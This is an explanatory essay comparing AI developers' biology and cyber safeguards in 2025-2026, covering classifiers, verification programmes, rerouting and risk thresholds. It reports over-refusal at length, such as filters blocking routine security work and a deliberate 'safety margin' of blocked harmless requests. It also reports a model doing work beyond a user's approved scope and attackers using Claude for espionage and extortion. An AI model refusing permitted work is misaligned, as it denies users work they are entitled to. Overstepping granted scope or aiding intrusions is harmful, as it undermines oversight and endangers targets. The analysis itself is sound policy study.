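The models are too old for these figures to show how well the safeguards of 2026 work. But the figures do show why developers might want evidence about a user from outside the conversation, since an attacker can't supply it just by typing a sentence.

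### How the biology classifiers work and what they cost

Anthropic based the biology classifiers it switched on in May 2025 on a written list of uses, which it calls a constitution. The list separates prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and borderline uses that might be permissible but are relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and allow the rest. The classifiers cover only a narrow range of information.

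Anthropic also planned for scientists whose work fell inside that range. It could exempt an organisation from some of the blocking after checking that it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage rules. So from the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a form of verified access, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities it blocks for everyone else.

Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the research version of their classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer requests. It also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that such classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models for users.

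Anthropic reduced these drawbacks with a two-stage design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a small detector that uses little compute checks every exchange, with a larger classifier as the second stage. This version refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. That figure covers requests on every subject, so it can't be compared with the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues found for security work alone.

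### The same filter with a hundred times as many users

An example with invented numbers shows how the volume of legitimate work affects how many legitimate requests a filter blocks. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 security requests and 1,000 biology requests, and 1 request in 1,000 is malicious. The filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

| | Security | Biology |
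|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious requests | 100 | 1 |
| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | about 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 999 | about 10 |
| Share of blocked requests that are malicious | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The filter's precision, shown in the last row, is the same in both fields, but the burden on legitimate users is a hundred times greater in security. A company will hear many more complaints about the security filter and may lose customers.

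Volume alone is still a poor reason to go without the security filter, because that filter also stops a hundred times as many attacks as the biology filter. In both fields, the filter blocks about ten and a half legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it is worth having if stopping one malicious request does more good than blocking ten or eleven legitimate ones does harm. In biology that is easy to believe, since a single attack could start a pandemic. In security it depends on the request, because helping to shut down a hospital is far worse than helping someone deface a website.

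The error rate matters more than the volume, and it is probably higher in security because legitimate and malicious requests look so similar. If the filter wrongly blocked 12.2% of legitimate security requests, the refusal rate in the student competition, it would block about 12,200 of them to stop the same 95 attacks, or about 128 for each attack. A developer can lower this number by blocking a narrower range of requests or exempting people it has vetted, and it can also make each wrongful block less disruptive. OpenAI and Anthropic tried all three in 2026.

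### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Trusted Access for Cyber, which accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, let individuals verify their identity on a website and companies request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

For everyone else, OpenAI used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect very little traffic, though it might sometimes include work unrelated to security. Users whose accounts had triggered the safeguards could regain the newer model by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of whole accounts.

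Sending a request to an older model makes a filter's mistake less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Rerouting protects against attackers only if the older model is clearly worse at hacking, and Irregular's tests had left that in doubt for GPT-5.2.

In April, OpenAI opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added more levels of access. It offered users at the highest levels GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. According to Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026), the scheme had four levels by May, ranging from ordinary access without verification to invitation-only access to the most permissive model.

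OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that customers may face limits on the more permissive models if OpenAI can't see how those customers use them, for example because they have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. An identity check shows who opened an account, but a developer still has to watch for harmful use by that person and for anyone else using the account.

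### Anthropic's categories and its safety margin

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. At first it had a single level of access. Cycode, a security company that joined, said that approval unlocked high-risk work with a clear defensive purpose, while Anthropic continued to block everyone from uses such as writing ransomware.

For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, Anthropic published a more detailed list with four categories.

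| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, turning flaws into working attacks, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, listing publicly visible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
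| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The list resembles the one for biology, but the borderline area is much larger. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and neither is visible in the request. Defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, but Anthropic blocks them because they are so harmful when misused.

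Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company expected this to frustrate users. The company accepted that frustration so that it could release the model for other kinds of work.

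Anthropic then made the filter stricter under outside pressure. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported gap in its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The company trained a new classifier to close the gap and restored access on 1 July, but admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, so the new classifier hindered legitimate users while withholding little from attackers.

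When the classifiers flag a cyber request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported in the system card that this made Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

### Complaints from security workers

Anthropic said that requests to Fable 5 fell back to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CSO, a security news site. But Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests the system rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign.

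Both accounts can be true. If 4% of all sessions concerned security, Anthropic could reroute every one of them and still stay below 5%. A figure for all users is therefore little evidence of how often people who do security work are rerouted, and Anthropic would need to publish the rate for that group to resolve the question. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

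In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), who works in security testing, complained that Anthropic's safeguards were both too strict and too lax. In April he asked Claude about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code, and Anthropic's filter blocked the question as a cyber violation. He applied to the verification programme and was approved a few days later, but thought the vetting was not very robust. He reported that the model would then also do work that Anthropic had told him the approval did not cover.

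Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber filter has a higher false-alarm rate than its biology filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates. In September 2026 those categories included biology but not cyber. Anthropic does not give either filter's rate.

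### What verification asks of defenders

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
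| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must be ready to show a government ID. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised industry credentials must have at least two certified testers, a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data, and attacks that cause physical damage, and it generally requires users to let it keep their data.

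These checks are much better evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but they exclude some legitimate users. An independent penetration tester can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover authorised break-ins. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and about places where a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. The filter may still block permitted work, even for approved users. In the 6 October version of the rules, Anthropic said that Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

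Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points to the broader problem that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that fails the vetting may lose business to a competitor that passes. OpenAI has said that it doesn't think anyone should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. It wants to rely on objective criteria and automated checks, though it still chooses the criteria.

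Anthropic has also tried giving defenders finished results without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't ask the scanner for a working attack, which avoids much of the problem of judging intent. But this approach helps only with tasks that Anthropic or its partners have built a product for, so a tester who needs to try an unusual idea still needs direct access to the model.

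### Leaving cyber training out of Claude Opus 5

A developer can also try to make the model itself less capable of attacks. ITPro reported that Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability during training. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic deliberately left out training on cyber tasks, as it had for Opus 4.8.

The model still improved a good deal at them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes this to its greater general ability. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. This combination is useful because someone who repairs software mainly needs to find the flaws. But it also shows the limits of the method, since a model that understands code well enough to program well will notice security mistakes without special training.

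Because Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5, Anthropic could use a looser filter. Opus 5 may search source code for flaws, but the filter blocks penetration tests, the writing of attack programs, and searches for flaws in finished programs without their source code. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from deeplearning.ai, describes a filter with two stages, like the later biology system. A detector reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious requests to a second check. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter flags. Organisations already in the Cyber Verification Program could use a less restricted version of Opus 5.

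Anthropic expected Opus 5's filter to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This forecast came from Anthropic's own testing and covers all interventions, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining interventions would be mistakes.

In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that keeping cyber tasks out of training would gain some time but "won't work for long". He seems to have been right about the timing. By October, Anthropic was calling Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet, even though it had tried to keep that line of models weaker at hacking.

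### Whether the difficulty justified waiting

At the start of June 2026, Anthropic still lacked cyber safeguards that it considered strong and precise enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. About a week later, it released Fable 5 with a filter that it considered strong but that was clearly imprecise. Anthropic had decided to accept many mistakes rather than withhold the whole model.

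Anthropic made the same choice in biology, where legitimate and harmful work can also look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which reduced biology requests sent to an older model by about 85%. The filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic set up a separate verification programme for life scientists.

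This weakens the claim that refusing requests is a problem only in cyber. The biology filter of 2025 caused less trouble partly because it was narrow. When Anthropic wanted to block a much wider range of biology, it had the same trouble with legitimate users and used the same remedies. Cyber still has many more people doing ambiguous work every day, so a filter of the same breadth will disrupt more of them.

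Most of the parts needed for a cyber filter already existed in May 2025. Anthropic had a method for training classifiers from a written list, a way to exempt vetted organisations, and older models that could have answered flagged requests. It lacked a good list for cyber, staff to build and test the filter, and a way to vet far more people. Anthropic could find the staff when it wanted to. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved people from other teams and doubled the number working on the safeguards.

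The best argument for waiting is that Claude Opus 4 could give attackers only fairly modest help. A filter as broad as Fable 5's would have interrupted a lot of ordinary security work for little gain, and defenders would have had no verification scheme to use.

This argument is much weaker against a narrow filter. Anthropic could have started by blocking requests about ransomware, self-spreading malware and sabotage of physical systems, which few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about, while still allowing penetration testing. Such a filter would probably have missed most of the espionage campaign of September 2025, whose individual steps resembled ordinary testing, so Anthropic would still have needed to monitor accounts. But it would have made some serious crimes harder while barely hindering defenders, and Anthropic would have had a year to learn where the filter went wrong before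 it had to protect a model as capable as Fable 5.

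## Whether biology and cyber were held to the same standard of evidence

The charge against the developers is that they added protections when they couldn't tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but released models without comparable protections when they couldn't tell whether they would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. This charge holds only where the doubt was similar in both fields, because a developer that had shown its model to be poor at hacking could fairly leave cyber protections out.

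Even in biology, developers did not always add protections when they were unsure of the risk. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 without High protections, although the model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test meant to measure hands-on knowledge, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* A month later, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although two of its virology scores were inconclusive. The charge of a double standard fits the decisions on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 better than it fits those on some other models that year.

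### The 2025 decisions on four points

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | Yes, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no at Anthropic |
| Default when results were unclear | Anthropic had to treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such rule but added protections anyway. | No developer had such a rule. OpenAI kept its models below High, and Google DeepMind answered its alert with more testing and faster work on protections. |
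| Evidence that counted | Written tests, expert judgement and, at Anthropic, trials with people | Mostly automated hacking challenges and simulated networks |
| Real-world harm required | No | No |

The clearest difference is that Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The company had said it didn't know where to put one, but it had already worked around a similar difficulty with AI systems that automate AI research. Its 2025 policy had two thresholds for those systems, and Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model hadn't reached an easier checkpoint, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. A cyber checkpoint, such as breaking into a practice network of a stated size without help, would have given Anthropic something to rule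 out while it worked on the final threshold.

Anthropic did not need a threshold to act early, either. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy let it release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. Anthropic did this for biology in May 2025. It could also have added cyber protections voluntarily, as it did a year later with Mythos Preview, but without a cyber threshold it never had to explain why it hadn't.

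OpenAI read its results differently in the two domains. Being close to the threshold was enough for a High rating in biology, while a model could avoid one in cyber by falling short on one of three tests. When the definition of a threshold has several parts, developers tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, because they have to establish every part to find that it has, and a single missing part is enough to find that it hasn't. Biology has this problem too, since nobody can ethically test the whole route to a weapon. But OpenAI activated the protections for biology even though its experts had said that an undergraduate would still need practical skills.

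The evidence for biology and cyber differed less in kind than the table may suggest. Ho and Berg counted the biology evaluations in the developers' reports and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest included expert questioning and Anthropic's planning trial. For cyber, none of the three described a controlled trial of how much a model helped human hackers. OODA Loop's *'All it will take is one screw-up'*, which summarises a press report on the developers' biology tests, points out that testers can measure hacking in a purely digital environment. If ease of testing were the guide, controlled trials would therefore be more common for cyber than for biology.

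Developers did not require evidence of real-world harm in either field, so critics who say they waited for proof of cyber harm are slightly wrong. OpenAI raised its cyber rating in February 2026 because of test scores, and admitted that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic had evidence of actual misuse by September 2025, when it caught the espionage group GTG-1002 using Claude, but it still set no cyber threshold. It was at fault for never having said what evidence would be enough.

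### What the published critics compare

None of the main published critics makes the charge as stated above. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, comes closest. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he reviews the biology and cyber tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and finds much the same fault in both fields.

In Stein-Perlman's biology example from OpenAI, o3 did well on one of four tests and matched or beat the experts on the other three, yet OpenAI didn't explain why the model fell short of High. In his cyber example, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 70% on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges without using the internet, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it. At Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three simulated networks. Claude Opus 4 did better, but its results were unpublished, and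 Stein-Perlman inferred that they must have been high.

He also thinks that developers underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Such problems can affect any automated test, so they mattered most in cyber, where the verdicts depended almost entirely on automated tests. He judged in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that Google's cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed good in themselves, but that running them better might well have revealed dangerous abilities.

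In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber was vague and required automation, even though a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. But he does not argue that the developers were too relaxed about cyber compared with biology. In the same post he called both kinds of misuse relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a company can withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it became large. That expectation is reasonable for cyber but much less reassuring for biology, where a small attack with a contagious agent can grow without any further help from the attacker or the model.

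The other critics wrote only about biology. Ho and Berg, who thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, added that a low score on a biology test is good evidence of safety, but a high score is ambiguous. They also suggested that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. The same incentive exists in cyber, though they don't discuss it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued, by contrast, that policy should rest on more precise accounts of how a model raises the risk of physical harm, and on realistic tests with proper controls. By that standard, developers may have been wrong to accept weak evidence in biology, and the remedy would be to require stronger evidence in both biology and cyber. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*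 (2025), a review of how developers report their tests, also leaves out cyber, covering only chemistry and biology, and calls for more openness.

Another proposal would change how developers respond to inconclusive results. Developers would keep their existing biological thresholds as red lines but add warning levels below them. Each level would correspond to something they can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. Reaching a level would trigger protections chosen in advance. Partial evidence would then count towards more protection, and a company that didn't want to add protections would have to explain why.

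Supporters of the idea argue for it in biology, but it would work at least as well in cyber. A tester can time how long a beginner takes to get into a practice network and count how often a professional has to step in. Google DeepMind already uses a version of the idea in its alert thresholds for both fields, but it doesn't name the protections in advance.

### How uncertain the biological evidence was

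The developers had little direct evidence about laboratory work when they made their decisions. A much better test appeared in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported a randomised trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio paid for the trial, so it appears to be the larger study that Anthropic was helping to fund when it released Claude Opus 4.

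The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 76 had the ordinary internet, and the other 77 participants also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

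Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These figures alone show no sign of uplift, but so few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting any. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Given the rate they saw in the group without models, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

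Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

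Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to well over a doubling. They put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The same statistical model estimated the benefit for the whole sequence of three core tasks at 1.32, not the 2.9 that multiplying 1.42 across the tasks would give.

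The models' high scores on written tests had not translated into better results in the lab, and the participants' records suggest why. For one task, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

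This makes the 2025 biology decisions look cautious, though not foolish. The trial could overstate the danger because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It could also understate the danger, because the models have improved and a determined attacker might learn to use them better than students with four hours' training. The top of the interval for a typical task is slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable in its planning trial, but the comparison is inconclusive because Anthropic's trial scored written plans and this one measured success at laboratory tasks.

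In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", as Transformer reported, so the decision no longer rested only on doubt. Anthropic still said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and the trial had just found a large gap between the two.

### Cyberattacks that had already happened

Cyber had far more evidence of misuse. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few biological attacks to study, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from using biological weapons. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet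 the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. These figures fit Amodei's view that people seldom have both the skill and the wish to kill.

By the end of 2025, criminals had used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations, and a state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 targets. Nobody had reported a biological attack carried out with AI. If developers had ranked the two risks by recorded misuse, they would have put cyber first.

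Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about four months after it released Claude Opus 4 and two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. This timing is a slight defense of the developers' earlier decisions, which should be judged on what they knew then, but not of Anthropic's decisions in the months after it detected the campaign.

A long record of attacks can also be a reason to wait, because a developer can learn from it and adjust. The need for precaution may therefore fall as the evidence grows, so a fair comparison needs a way to weigh the two together.

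### A rule that allows different burdens of proof

The best defence of the developers is that equal doubt doesn't call for equal action. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that a model would do serious harm if released without protections. The protections cost *C*, in blocked requests, computing power and staff time, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, they avert a loss *L*. On average they save *p* × *L*, so they are worth having when

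*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The developer should protect when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss averted. The values in this table are hypothetical, and their units don't matter because the rule uses only the ratio of cost to loss.

| Hypothetical case | Cost of protection | Loss averted | Protect when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
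| Biology | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Cyber, broad filter | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Cyber, broad filter, counting many ordinary attacks | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Cyber, narrow filter | 0.2 | 4 | 5% |

Under this rule, all the usual reasons for treating cyber less cautiously either increase the downside of protection or reduce the harm it prevents. The downside is larger if defenders need the capability, or if a filter can't tell them from attackers. Protection prevents less harm if a single attack does limited damage, or if attackers could do most of that damage with tools they already have.

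If a developer puts the probability of serious harm at 10% in both fields, the values in the first two rows imply that it should protect against biological misuse but not cyber misuse. Anyone who compared only the probabilities would see a double standard, but the developer would be applying the same rule to both risks. In this sense, the rule justifies different burdens of proof, because it supports acting on a suspicion in biology but asking for much better evidence in cyber.

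The last two rows show how easily the gap can shrink. A developer that counts the harm from thousands of ordinary crimes, instead of one spectacular attack, may find that protection averts six times as much harm. A filter that blocks only requests for ransomware and similar crimes averts less harm than a broad one, but costs so much less that it could be worth having at a probability of 5%. In either case, the developer in the example should protect against both risks. The defence is therefore much stronger against a demand for broad cyber restrictions in 2025 than against a demand for narrow ones.

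Nobody knows the real values. The rule also uses averages, so it gives no extra weight to a loss that people can't recover from. And it treats the decision as final, although a developer can add protections later. Correcting these two limits would probably increase the difference between the two fields, because a pandemic is harder to undo than a cyberattack and leaves less time to react.

### What the rule does not excuse

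Even if a developer's trigger is as high as 30%, it can't know that it is below the trigger until it has said which harm it means, estimated how likely that harm is and decided how much protection would cost. Anthropic published none of this for cyber. Without a stated threshold, any test result was compatible with doing nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had set a high threshold or none. Stelling and colleagues make a related point about all the frameworks they assessed: a developer that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still sets a limit implicitly, through the protections it chooses, and outsiders then have trouble scrutinising that limit.

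OpenAI did better here because it had defined High capability in cyber and chosen the passing scores in advance, though it kept the scores secret. It could use these criteria to defend requiring more evidence in cyber than in biology.

The rule also gives no support to weaker testing in cyber, and if anything it points the other way. A test is worth most when its result could change the decision. With a trigger as low as 1%, few biology tests can do that. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, defined here as doubling a novice's odds of success. It runs a trial with a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the trial finds nothing. The probability falls to

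(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

That is still seven times the trigger, so the developer should keep its protections. Even if the developer fully accepted the result of a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, its decision about biology might therefore not change.

Now suppose that in cyber the developer starts at 35%, with a trigger of 30%, and runs a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model and the same false alarm rate as before. The probability drops to about 5% if the trial finds nothing and rises to about 91% if it finds an effect. Either result would settle whether the trigger had been met. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate a fairly general point, which is that a developer that defends a high burden of proof in cyber has all the more to gain from careful cyber tests. In 2025 the developers ran their more elaborate tests with human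 participants in biology, where the results were less likely to change what they should do.

Developers also have to apply the rule again when the evidence changes. After September 2025, Anthropic knew that attackers would use Claude for serious intrusions. It could still argue that the espionage campaign was far smaller than the disasters it feared, and that such a disaster remained unlikely. But that argument would depend on the size of the harm, so Anthropic would need to give a number or at least describe how much harm would be too much.

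### Explanations the developers did not give

Influences other than the reasons developers gave may have shaped their decisions. The following are conjectures, because no public document shows that any of them was decisive.

Revenue is the most obvious candidate explanation. Programmers pay for coding products, and a cyber filter interrupts them far more often than a biology filter does. A company that feared losing these customers would have a motive to delay cyber protections but little motive to delay biological ones. OpenAI let ordinary users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding product, keep its risky dual-use capabilities by default. That decision fits the revenue explanation and OpenAI's own explanation, that defenders need those capabilities, equally well.

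Anthropic's conduct in 2026 counts against a simple version of the theory. It kept Mythos Preview from general release and then put up with many complaints about Fable 5, so it was willing to annoy paying customers over cyber once it thought the danger was great enough. The work that a filter prevents is a loss to users, and it belongs in the rule above. Revenue distorts the decision only if a company gives its own lost sales more weight than users' loss, and outsiders can't measure whether one did.

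Biosecurity specialists may also have had more influence than computer security specialists. Anthropic consulted people from Deloitte and SecureBio on its biological threat model, and a wider group of experts at a meeting the Frontier Model Forum arranged. It called such consultations key to that part of its ASL-3 work. SecureBio also wrote one of the main virology tests. A developer that wanted a biological threshold in 2025 could therefore draw on people who had already worked out which threats to worry about and how to test for them.

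The specialists may have been right to push the companies as they did. Anthropic also had outside help with its cyber challenges. But in cyber it seems to have lacked an agreed view of how much help for attackers is too much, perhaps because security professionals deal with constant attacks and have no single catastrophe to organise their thinking around.

Imitation could explain why the companies moved within months of one another. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, and notes that some companies have since built classifiers for biological weapons like its own. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but once one developer had shown that a biology filter was practical, a rival without one would have looked careless. No developer had yet set such an example in cyber.

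A reputation for caution is valuable to a company. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that withholding a model from the public over its cyber abilities served Anthropic's "safety first" image while keeping independent experts from checking its claims, according to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. If she is right, a company could have earned the same credit by adding cyber protections in 2025. Reputation can explain the difference between the two fields only in combination with the burden on customers, because a biology filter let a developer look careful while inconveniencing very few of them.
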